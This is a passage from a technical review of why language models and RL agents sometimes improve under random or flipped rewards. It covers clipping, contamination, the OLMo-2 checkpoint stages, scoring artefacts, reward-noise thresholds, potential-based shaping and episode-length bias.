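The experiment is a stronger objection to the clipping explanation than the calculation is. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time and averages to zero, whereas a small bias from clipping could add up. As a rough illustration, the sum of *n* independent random pushes grows with √*n*, while the sum of a constant bias grows with *n*. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise in each update would therefore equal the accumulated noise after about 289 updates. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps of eight updates each, or 2,400 updates.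 The calculation therefore does not rule out an effect of clipping, but the unclipped runs that improved show that the model can gain without it.

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping instead reduces *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. In their experiments, entropy fell with clipping, meaning the model became more confident, and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, and greater confidence can't be the cause of gains that also occur when confidence falls. On harder training problems, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without lasting improvement.

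Differences in setup could explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box. They state that Shao and colleagues did not, but Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's official prompt, which contains that instruction. A difference in prompts could matter a great deal, because the prompt can change the model's score by almost 20 points. Chen and colleagues also mention a third group whose random-reward training gave no consistent improvement. That group used shorter answers, different problems, smaller batches and a learning rate five times lower.

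### Stronger models and random rewards

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already good at the training problems. Suppose that *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct. Under the true reward, the correct answers would together receive a total of *n*(1 − *n*/*G*) above the group average, before the division by the standard deviation. Random rewards take some of this away, and the researchers call the loss the damage, Δ. Its average and variance are

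$$
\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.
$$

With 8 correct answers out of 16, the average damage is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, the average falls to 1.75 and the variance to 0.44. Training should therefore be steadier for a stronger model. The researchers did observe large fluctuations in models that started at around 50% accuracy, and smoother progress as accuracy approached 70%.

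The formula does not explain why accuracy should rise. The average damage equals the total that the correct answers would have received, so nothing is left to favour them. The formula gives the same result for 2 correct answers out of 16 as for 14, so a run that drifts at random could settle at low accuracy as easily as at high accuracy, because it changes more slowly at both. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models less of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones, but this concerns how the errors are distributed and leaves the average net effect at zero.

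The experiments on other models are more informative. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, improved with random rewards. In one run without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150 when its updates became too large. QwQ-32B also improved early in training on harder problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may well be contaminated, gained less.

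These results show that the effect is not confined to the Qwen-Math models and that possible contamination does not guarantee large gains, but they don't show that the gains occur without contamination. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they count Llama among the uncontaminated families. They treat QwQ, which comes from the same team as Qwen, as uncontaminated because nobody has reported otherwise. The partial-prompt test would be a simple way to check both models.

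### Narrow and broad sets of training problems

In August 2026, Clay and colleagues reported that the choice of training problems can determine whether random rewards help. They drew the rewards at random between 0 and 1 and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied requests from chatbot users. The model improved on mathematics tests when trained on the mathematics problems, as in the earlier experiments, but when trained on the chatbot requests it hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

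They also trained OLMo 3, a newer model from the Allen Institute, with random rewards. These are the approximate scores of a version that had already been trained to follow instructions, before and after 400 steps on 100 mathematics problems:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 32% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65% | 62% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79% | 77% |

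With random rewards on 10,000 mixed problems, all three scores collapsed. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards on a narrow set of problems make the model more certain of whatever it already tends to write, which helps Qwen and harms OLMo. On a broad set, they suggest, random rewards reinforce arbitrary responses to everything.

Their comparison changed both the number of problems and the subject, so it can't show which mattered. The OLMo result is also hard to reconcile with any explanation based on existing strengths. A model that already solves 86% of school mathematics problems should mostly become more certain of correct solutions, and by Chen and colleagues' formula its training should be fairly stable. Both explanations could still hold if its accuracy on the 100 training problems was much lower than on GSM8K, which it may have been. Measuring that accuracy before training,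 and giving the model the partial-prompt test on the same problems, would help distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of memorised answers.

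## Random rewards at successive stages of a language model's training

Qwen's training data are not public, so outside researchers can't check when the model acquired the answers or habits that random rewards brought out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published its training data and saved copies of the model throughout training. Mao and colleagues trained these copies with true rewards and with rewards decided by coin flips, and compared the gains. They propose that the gain from random rewards measures *dormant capability*, an ability that a model has acquired but does not yet use reliably.

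The proposal responds to an old objection to *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to find out what the model represents. The classifier can learn the task from its training labels, so its success may reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in 2019 and gave classifiers random labels to see how much they could memorise. Mao and colleagues instead keep all correct answers out of the training signal.

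### The saved copies and the problems

According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers first pretrained the 7B model on 3.9 trillion tokens. In a much shorter second stage, called *mid-training*, they trained it on selected web pages and synthetic mathematics data while lowering the learning rate to zero. They ran this stage three times, on 50 billion tokens each, and averaged the resulting models. Mao and colleagues used 25 *checkpoints* (saved copies of the model's weights) from pretraining and 12 from one of the mid-training runs.

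The experiment used 1,000 arithmetic word problems generated from templates, 200 of which were held out for testing. Each training run consisted of 500 updates with GRPO. For each update, the model wrote a group of four answers to one problem, and the algorithm adjusted a small set of added weights while the original network stayed fixed. Depending on the run, each answer was rewarded either for giving the correct number or by a coin flip. In one out of every eight coin-flip groups, all four flips agreed, so the reward had no effect. Each checkpoint had four runs with true rewards and eight with random ones, for a total of 444 runs across all checkpoints.

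If *J*(θ) is the test accuracy of a model with weights θ, the gain from random rewards is

$$
\Delta_{\text{rand}}(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_{500})\big] - J(\theta_0),
$$

where θ₀ is the checkpoint, θ₅₀₀ is the model after 500 updates, and the average is over repeated runs.

### Three stages

The researchers describe three stages, which they call dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). These are their main examples:

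| Checkpoint | Stage | Accuracy before | Mean gain, true reward | Mean gain, random reward | Final accuracy of random-reward runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | Dormant | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0–2.0% |
| Pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | Receptive | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | 2.0–13.0% |
| Mid-training, 5 billion further tokens | Autodidactic | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 2.5–77.5% |

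Four of the eight random-reward runs at the mid-training checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these account for the large average. The other four ended at 17.5% or below.

A checkpoint's accuracy before reinforcement learning did not predict how much it would improve with true rewards. The model scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, but the best true-reward run reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one.

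How much text a model needs to leave the dormant stage probably depends on what the text contains. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on text that was one-fifth high-quality mathematics. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning with correct-answer rewards raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Some runs from such early checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported figures exclude them. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning, but making the model four times larger did not.

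### Variation during mid-training

The gain of 26.8 points is the largest among the twelve mid-training checkpoints. Only three checkpoints, those after 5, 21 and 42 billion tokens, gained more than 10 points, and the worst result was a loss of 11.8 points. At the end of mid-training, random rewards lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average.

Averaging the published scores over all twelve checkpoints gives a gain of about 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining. Mid-training mainly affected how much the scores of individual runs changed. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or above, while 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% at one of the evaluations, held every 100 updates, but ended below it.

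Mao and colleagues also compared final scores under random rewards across the two phases. Mid-training checkpoints finished 17.3 points higher on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. About 15 of those points were present before any reinforcement learning.

The stages are less distinct on other tasks. In one, the model read invented facts about people and cities and answered questions such as where someone's teacher lives. After 462 billion tokens, true rewards raised accuracy from 3.0% to about 97%. In mid-training, the best random-reward runs reached about 80% at three of the four checkpoints tested, which the researchers count as a similar pattern. But the model already scored between 46.5% and 66.0% in mid-training before any reward training, and random rewards lowered its accuracy on average at all four checkpoints.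 After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, they lowered it from 55.0% to an average of 18.2%. The model was therefore not autodidactic on this task, by the definition of the gain.

On Python programming problems, true and random rewards both first produced gains in mid-training, so there was no clear receptive stage. In OLMo-3-7B, random rewards helped only late in mid-training, when they raised average arithmetic accuracy from 30.0% to 47.7%. Four of the eight runs gained more than 10 points, and the best reached 90.0%. A smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, never got past the receptive stage.

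### Two models trained on the same answers

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain the difference between two OLMo-2 checkpoints, the last from pretraining and the first from mid-training. Each model wrote four answers to each of 500 problems. The researchers then trained both models on both sets of answers, using identical coin flips, and repeated the experiment 16 times. The data did not change as the models learned, as in offline reinforcement learning.

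| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair, both models trained on the same wrongly rewarded answers, so the difference in how much they changed cannot be due to the number of such answers. In one run, the mid-training model reached 80.0% using only answers from the lower-scoring model.

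The statistical evidence is narrower than the table suggests, because only one of the six tests planned before the experiment remained significant after correction. That test showed that the mid-training model's accuracy changed more, up or down, when both models trained on the pretraining model's answers. The tests did not establish that the mid-training model improved more often. With the mid-training model's own answers, its average gain was 10.7 points larger (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0), but the planned test counted how many of the 16 pairs favoured each model, and the split of 11 to 5 was not significant.

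This experiment didn't use clipping, so clipping can't have produced its gains. In an earlier set of runs with clipping enabled, no token's probability moved past the clipping limit, yet some random-reward runs gained more than 30 points.

### Prompts without a problem

Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens to find out what the problems contributed. They used the checkpoint at the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5% on the real test problems. In one condition they kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final number after four hash signs, and in another they made the whole prompt random tokens. They also tried real problems, problems with the words shuffled, and unrelated questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, each with the same instruction.

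| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Shuffled problems | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| MMLU questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

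A model can therefore improve at arithmetic after training on prompts that contain no arithmetic problems. The instruction alone may make it write something like a worked solution, and the random updates then change how it writes such solutions.

Accuracy rose or fell by an average of 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 points without it. This difference remained significant after correction for all 290 of the study's exploratory tests. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none without it did, but that difference was not significant, and average accuracy was lower with the instruction. The result is therefore good evidence that these prompts make accuracy change more, but not that they improve it.

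The researchers also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "number" from the random prompts without the instruction, but not from those with it. Removing only the instruction would have isolated its effect.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed similar patterns in eight runs per condition. With the instruction, four Qwen runs gained more than 10 points and the best reached 91.5%. One Llama run rose from 25.5% to 64.0%, but Llama's average fell. Neither model had a large gain without the instruction.

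### Why the coin flips carry no information about correctness

The researchers prove that a coin flip cannot tell the model which answers are right. Let *X*ₜ be the prompt at step *t*, *C*ₜ whether the sampled answer is correct, *R*ₜ the reward and *H*ₜ everything that has happened in training so far. If the reward is independent of the prompt, the answer and the history, then

$$
I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0,
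$$

where *I* is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

They extend this to the whole course of training by imagining two runs with different answer checkers. One checker might mark the right answers as correct and the other the wrong ones. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same random draws for prompts, answers and rewards:

1. At the first step, the same weights and random draws produce the same answers.
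2. The rewards are also the same, because neither run consults its checker.
3. The algorithm therefore makes the same update in both runs.
4. The second step starts from identical weights, so the argument repeats to the end of training.

Swapping the checker changes nothing about the trained model, which therefore cannot have learned from the reward what counts as correct.

The theorem does not rule out other sources of information. The prompt can indicate the kind of task, and the model's own answers draw on what it learned in pretraining. The update rule can also favour some kinds of answer regardless of whether they are right, for example by making short answers more likely.

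Choosing a run by its test score also reintroduces information about the correct answers. Picking the best of eight runs conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but that can be enough to choose a model that scores 77.5% over one that scores 2.5%. The researchers' charts show the best run at each checkpoint, although their definition uses the average. They also chose the learning rate and another setting after 1,224 exploratory runs on mid-training checkpoints.

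Under the definition, the average random-reward gain is a lower bound on what training without correctness feedback could achieve, since other such methods might do better. A negative bound is of little use, because leaving the model unchanged gives a gain of zero.

### How random updates can improve a model

The mathematics of the update helps to explain why runs from the same checkpoint ended so far apart. For *G* answers to a prompt, let *S*ᵢ be the direction in which the weights must move to make answer *i* more probable, and *A*ᵢ its advantage. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the update is proportional to

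$$
\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i S_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{a_G}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\big[S S^{\top}\big],
$$

where *a*_*G* is the average squared advantage, or 0.875 for groups of four. As with any coin-flip reward without clipping, the average update is zero. The covariance describes the size and direction of the random movement, and it depends on the answers the model tends to write.

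If all four answers are identical, they share the same *S*, and the advantages add up to zero, so nothing changes. If two answers use step-by-step working and two give only a number, the coin flips may favour either style. The model therefore drifts at random among ways of answering that it already uses. It sometimes settles on a good one, but further random updates can move it away again. In a small experiment, the researchers gave the model true rewards for 50 updates and random ones for the remaining 450. One run had reached 90.5% accuracy by update 100 but finished at 3.0%.

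Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to the weights of trained language models, without any reinforcement learning, and measured how often a model improved at a task. Larger models improved more often, and on some tasks most random changes helped. The changes that helped most with one task tended to harm performance on others. They suggest that these results may partly explain gains from random rewards, since an update in the wrong direction may still happen to be good enough.

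Unlike coin-flip training, their practical method uses correct answers to select the best modified models, then combines those models' answers by vote. On GSM8K, they found that 19.0 points of the improvement came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in an unaccepted format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had answered wrongly.

### Solving the problem or presenting the answer

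Format also affects the OLMo-2 results. The main scoring program looked for a number after the four hash signs, then for other signs of an answer, and otherwise took the last number in the text. Mao and colleagues rescored the 15 random-reward runs that had ended at 50% or above, requiring the answer line that the prompt asked for. All 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models were producing correct numbers, but not in the requested format.

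A further scoring problem changes the comparison between the pretraining and mid-training models. After solving a problem, a model may go on to invent another question, and the program may then take its number from the wrong part of the text. In the experiment with shared answers, the researchers therefore also scored only the text before any new question:

| Source of the answers | Model trained | Main score, before and after | Score before a new question, before and after |
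|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

With this scoring, the pretraining model initially did much better than the mid-training model. Random rewards made the pretraining model worse and raised the mid-training model to roughly the level the pretraining model had reached without any reinforcement learning. Early mid-training may have taught the model a way of answering that hid an ability it already had. During random-reward training, the share of the mid-training model's answers containing a final-answer marker fell from 93.5% to about half, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

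The same problem affects the receptive stage. Up to 39 of the 79.5 points gained with true rewards at the end of pretraining could have come from learning to stop after the answer. Mao and colleagues have not validated the alternative scoring, and they acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way to produce answers it could already work out.

The random-reward runs differed from the true-reward runs in one other setting, an extra term in the update that slightly lowers the probability of whatever the model has just written. The term uses no information about correctness, but because of it, the difference between the runs is not due only to the reward.

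### Contamination and familiar kinds of problem

Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains on MATH-500 to contamination. The OLMo-2 problems were newly generated, so memorised answers to the test questions are unlikely to explain gains of 50 points or more. Together with the gains from prompts that contained no problem, this is good evidence that contamination does not explain all improvements from random rewards. It does not show how much contamination contributed to Qwen's scores on older tests.

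OLMo-2 had nonetheless seen many similar problems. Its mid-training data included the GSM8K training set and synthetic problems in the same style, and the large random-reward gains began when the developers added this material. The model may have learned a method for solving such problems that it could apply to new numbers. But the developers changed the rest of the data and the learning rate at the same time, so the cause of the gains cannot be determined by comparing checkpoints.

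Chance may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found no lasting gains from random rewards on their own new arithmetic problems. At the end of OLMo-2's mid-training, only 3 of 32 runs on real problems gained more than 10 points. At that rate, an experimenter who ran three would see no such gain about 74% of the time, since (29/32)³ ≈ 0.74.

This also makes the absence of a gain hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues found that incorrect rewards did not improve OLMo-2, and concluded that training had not activated any memorised answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the newer OLMo model, also treats the lack of benchmark gains from random rewards as evidence that the training data was uncontaminated. But Mao and colleagues obtained large gains from both model families on new arithmetic problems, so the effect depends on the checkpoint and the task as well as on contamination. *Checking the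 Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards in RLVR, calls the cause of the gains an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Comparing random rewards with repeated sampling

Researchers can also look for unused ability without training the model, by letting it answer each problem several times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

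$$
\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.
$$

A model that has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, which is its pass@32 on that problem. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@*k* before training with true rewards generally had a higher pass@*k* afterwards. They suggest using the earlier score to predict whether such training will work.

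Mao and colleagues leave the effect of random rewards on pass@*k* to future work. The checkpoints after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens would be a useful place to start. They had the same accuracy when the model always chose its most probable next token, but responded very differently to training with true rewards. After training with random rewards, average final accuracy was 3.0% from both checkpoints. If pass@*k* were higher at the later checkpoint, repeated sampling would have detected an ability that training with random rewards did not show.

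## Choosing the substitute reward and reading the result

The maze agents trained on fixed random rewards, while Qwen and OLMo trained on redrawn ones. The two kinds favour different behaviour, and a test for memorisation depends on which behaviour the reward favours. Researchers can often work this out with simple arithmetic before training begins.

### Flipping once and flipping afresh

Suppose that the experimenter reverses the sign of the true reward *r* with probability *p*, and flips a new coin at every visit. The agent then receives on average

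$$
\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r.
$$

When *p* is below one half, the average altered reward is the true reward times a positive number. Every policy's expected return shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. When *p* is one half, the average is zero for every action. When *p* is above one half, the altered reward favours the policy with the lowest true return.

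A two-action version of the grid game shows how fixed flips differ from fresh ones. The agent goes to either the red ball (+1) or the blue ball (−1), and the episode ends. With *p* = 0.3 and fresh flips, the average reward is 0.4 for red and −0.4 for blue, so the agent should always choose red. Remembering the last reward from a particular level doesn't help, because the next flip is independent of the previous one.

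If the experimenter instead flips each ball's sign once per level and keeps it, there are four kinds of level:

| Signs in the level | Share of levels | Red pays | Blue pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as usual | 49% | +1 | −1 | Red |
| Both flipped | 9% | −1 | +1 | Blue |
| Only red flipped | 21% | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Only blue flipped | 21% | +1 | +1 | Either |

Always choosing red still earns 0.4 on average. An agent that remembers each level earns +1 in 79% of levels and −1 in the rest, or 0.58. For any *p* up to one half, the advantage of remembering is

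$$
\big[1 - 2p(1-p)\big] - (1-2p) = 2p^2.
$$

That is 0.02 at *p* = 0.1, 0.18 at *p* = 0.3 and 0.5 at *p* = 0.5. A low flip rate makes a weak test because an agent can earn nearly all of the available return without memorising anything. The agent's choices are more revealing than its score. In the 9% of levels where both signs are flipped, an agent that follows the general rule takes the red ball, while an agent that has memorised the level takes the blue one.

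Fresh flips slow learning. To estimate the average reward of one action with a standard error half as large as the average, the agent has to try it about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*)² times. This comes to 21 tries at *p* = 0.3, 96 at *p* = 0.4 and 396 at *p* = 0.45. An experimenter who stops early could wrongly conclude that the agent isn't learning.

Fresh noise can also become fixed by accident. An agent with a replay buffer trains repeatedly on the same recorded reward, and an offline dataset stores only one reward draw per transition. The noise then averages out only across similar transitions, however many times the agent trains on the data.

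### The threshold in language-model training

When rewards are 0 or 1, the two kinds of error can have different rates. Let *f* be the probability that a wrong answer earns a 1 and *m* the probability that a correct answer earns a 0. *Checking the Checkers* gives the average reward as

$$
\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = f + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - f - m.
$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *f*, so *J* determines how much of the true signal remains. A fair coin has *f* = *m* = 1/2 and therefore *J* = 0, which agrees with the coin-toss theorem of Mao and colleagues.

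Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a model over time. In their simplified version of GRPO, the probability *q* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

$$
\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2,
$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive or zero, so *J* alone sets the direction. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative, and at zero there is only drift. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs under different amounts of noise, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell as the sign of *J* predicted. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, a method that estimates the error rates and adjusts for them, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), assumes from the outset that *J* is positive.

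The equation also predicts that noise with a positive *J* changes the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. The experiments support this less well. In *Checking the Checkers*, the model scored 20.8 without noise. At *J* = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected correct answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong answers. Training lasted only two passes through the problems, so slower learning may explain part of the loss, but the equation doesn't explain why one kind of noise always lowers the score more than the other at the same *J*.

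An experimenter can also flip the rewards of whole questions. In one experiment that the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of the training questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though *J* is 0.4 there and the equation predicts success. If the same questions stay flipped throughout training, a model could memorise which ones reward wrong answers. Its MATH-500 score would not show whether it had done so, so the experimenter would have to compare its answers to flipped and unflipped training questions.

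### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Fresh flips below the threshold are a special case of multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which never changes the best policy. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau use multipliers that differ between regions, which could change the best route even if every multiplier were positive.

An experimenter can also add rewards safely if they have a particular form. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if every move from state *s* to state *s*′ earns the extra reward

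$$
F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).
$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. It works because the potentials of the states in between cancel. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).
$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts.

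For example, let γ be 0.9 and give the square next to the red ball a potential of 5, with zero everywhere else. Stepping onto that square adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. An agent that steps on and then takes the ball gets a discounted total of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 in extra reward, and the total is still 0 if it steps on, off and on again before taking the ball. With a bonus of 4.5 for stepping on and no penalty for leaving, the agent would do best to step on and off until time ran out. Ng and colleagues showed that any added reward not based on a potential in this way can change the best policy in some environment.

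Shaping could provide a control that the 2018 experiments lacked. An experimenter could draw a random potential for every state, keep it fixed and add the resulting rewards to the true ones. The agent would receive fixed rewards that no general rule predicts, but would gain nothing by choosing its actions to suit them, because the best actions stay the same. If its performance fell as much as it does with random multipliers, the cause would be the difficulty of learning from erratic rewards, and the fall would be little evidence about memorisation. Unlike the actor, the critic would have to learn the random numbers to predict returns accurately, because the correct value of each state shifts by −Φ(*s*).

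Such rewards can still affect learning before the agent reaches the best policy. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a value-learning agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but takes its initial value estimates from the potential. A random potential therefore acts like arbitrary initial value estimates for every state, which the agent has to correct through experience.

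### Constant rewards and episode length

Adding the same amount to the reward at every step is harmless if every episode has the same length. If an agent can end an episode early or prolong it, a positive constant encourages longer episodes and a negative one encourages shorter ones.

Take the original grid game, where an episode ends at the red ball or after twenty moves, with the red ball five moves away. These are the undiscounted returns of three policies that avoid the blue ball:

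| Added to every move | Takes red on move 5 | Takes red on move 20 | Never takes red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Touching the red ball ends the episode, so an agent can learn which ball matters even from a constant reward per move. With an extra 0.1 per move, an agent that never touches the red ball gets more total reward than one that goes straight to it. The effect is stronger if the constant replaces the true reward. At −1 per move, going straight to the red ball gives a total reward of −5 and staying away gives −20, so the agent learns to find red balls although no reward depends on colour. At +1 per move, it learns to avoid them.

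Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, have studied this effect for years. One common method, GAIL, trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *D* that a step came from the expert, and rewards the agent for steps with a high *D*. One standard reward, −log(1 − *D*), is always positive, and another, log *D*, is always negative. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave 0.5 for every step, so the agent received a constant reward of about 0.69 and no information from the expert. On Hopper, where episodes end when the robot falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning.

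Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests of this effect in *DERAIL*. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 test and did worse than random play in the −1 test. A third implementation did the opposite. A researcher who had used only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one implementation. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong the episode survival bias and the tendency to end it termination bias.

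According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for such methods, a learned reward function has to get only the sign of the reward right in two standard tasks, Mountain Car and Cartpole. This also explains the good Cartpole scores with random multipliers. To avoid this problem, the library by default does not allow several of its algorithms to be trained on tasks where episodes vary in length. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed instead letting the agent learn a reward for the time after the episode has ended. According to the library's documentation, this removes the advantage of one algorithm over another but still lets all of them learn from the episode's ending.

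A random reward whose average is not zero acts like a constant reward with noise added. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is equivalent to a constant reward of 0.5 plus noise that averages zero. An agent that collects its own data will tend to prolong its episodes under such a reward, even if it cannot memorise a single draw. In offline learning, pessimism gives the agent a further reason to prolong them. Flipping a reward of 0 or 1 with probability *f* has a similar side effect, because it adds *f* to the expected reward at every step.

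An experimenter can centre the random rewards on zero, which removes the average bonus, or make all episodes equally long. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did the latter, replacing early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. If neither is practical, two extra runs with constant rewards of +1 and −1 will show how much of the score comes from episode length alone. Language models trained with GRPO mostly avoid the problem because each answer receives one reward regardless of length, and the algorithm subtracts the group average.

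### Learning the rewards within an episode

A high training return on fixed random rewards is evidence of memorisation only if the agent had no other way to discover the rewards. An agent with a memory may be able to discover them during the episode.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to play pairs of slot machines. For each episode they drew the two payout probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and kept them fixed for 100 plays. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs. After 20,000 episodes the researchers froze its weights and tested it on 300 new pairs. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, which is close to the best possible method. A network trained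 without the reward input performed at chance.

The test pairs were new, so stored facts about the training pairs could not have helped. The network had learned a procedure for trying both machines and settling on the better one.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, obtained similar results and extended them to small random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, where both the rewards and the effects of the actions were new each time. Their agent kept its memory across several episodes in the same environment. These are its average total rewards:

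| Problem | Random play | Best designed algorithm | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines, 100 plays | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 plays | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random environment, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random environment, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

For the slot machines, they also checked why the agent fell behind on the longest problem. They trained the same network by supervised learning to copy the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

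This could mislead a test for memorisation. Suppose each level has ten red balls, all worth +1 in half of the levels and all worth −1 in the other half, and each level keeps its sign. An agent that has memorised the signs takes every ball in the good levels and none in the bad ones, so it averages 5. An agent that hasn't memorised them but can remember rewards within a level can take one ball and use its reward to decide whether to take the other nine. It earns 10 in good levels and −1 in bad ones, which averages 4.5.

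| Agent | Training levels | New levels with new random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the sign of each level | 5.0 | 0 |
| Tries one ball, then decides | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Does both | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The agents' training returns are almost the same, and only new levels with new random signs distinguish them. Ordinary levels, where every red ball is worth +1, would be a poor substitute because a memorising agent might happen to take every ball in a level it does not recognise.

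This kind of adaptation could not have helped in the 2018 mazes, but it would matter in a repeat of the multiplier test with recurrent agents. A recurrent agent that receives its last reward as an input could learn each of a seed's three multipliers in a few steps.

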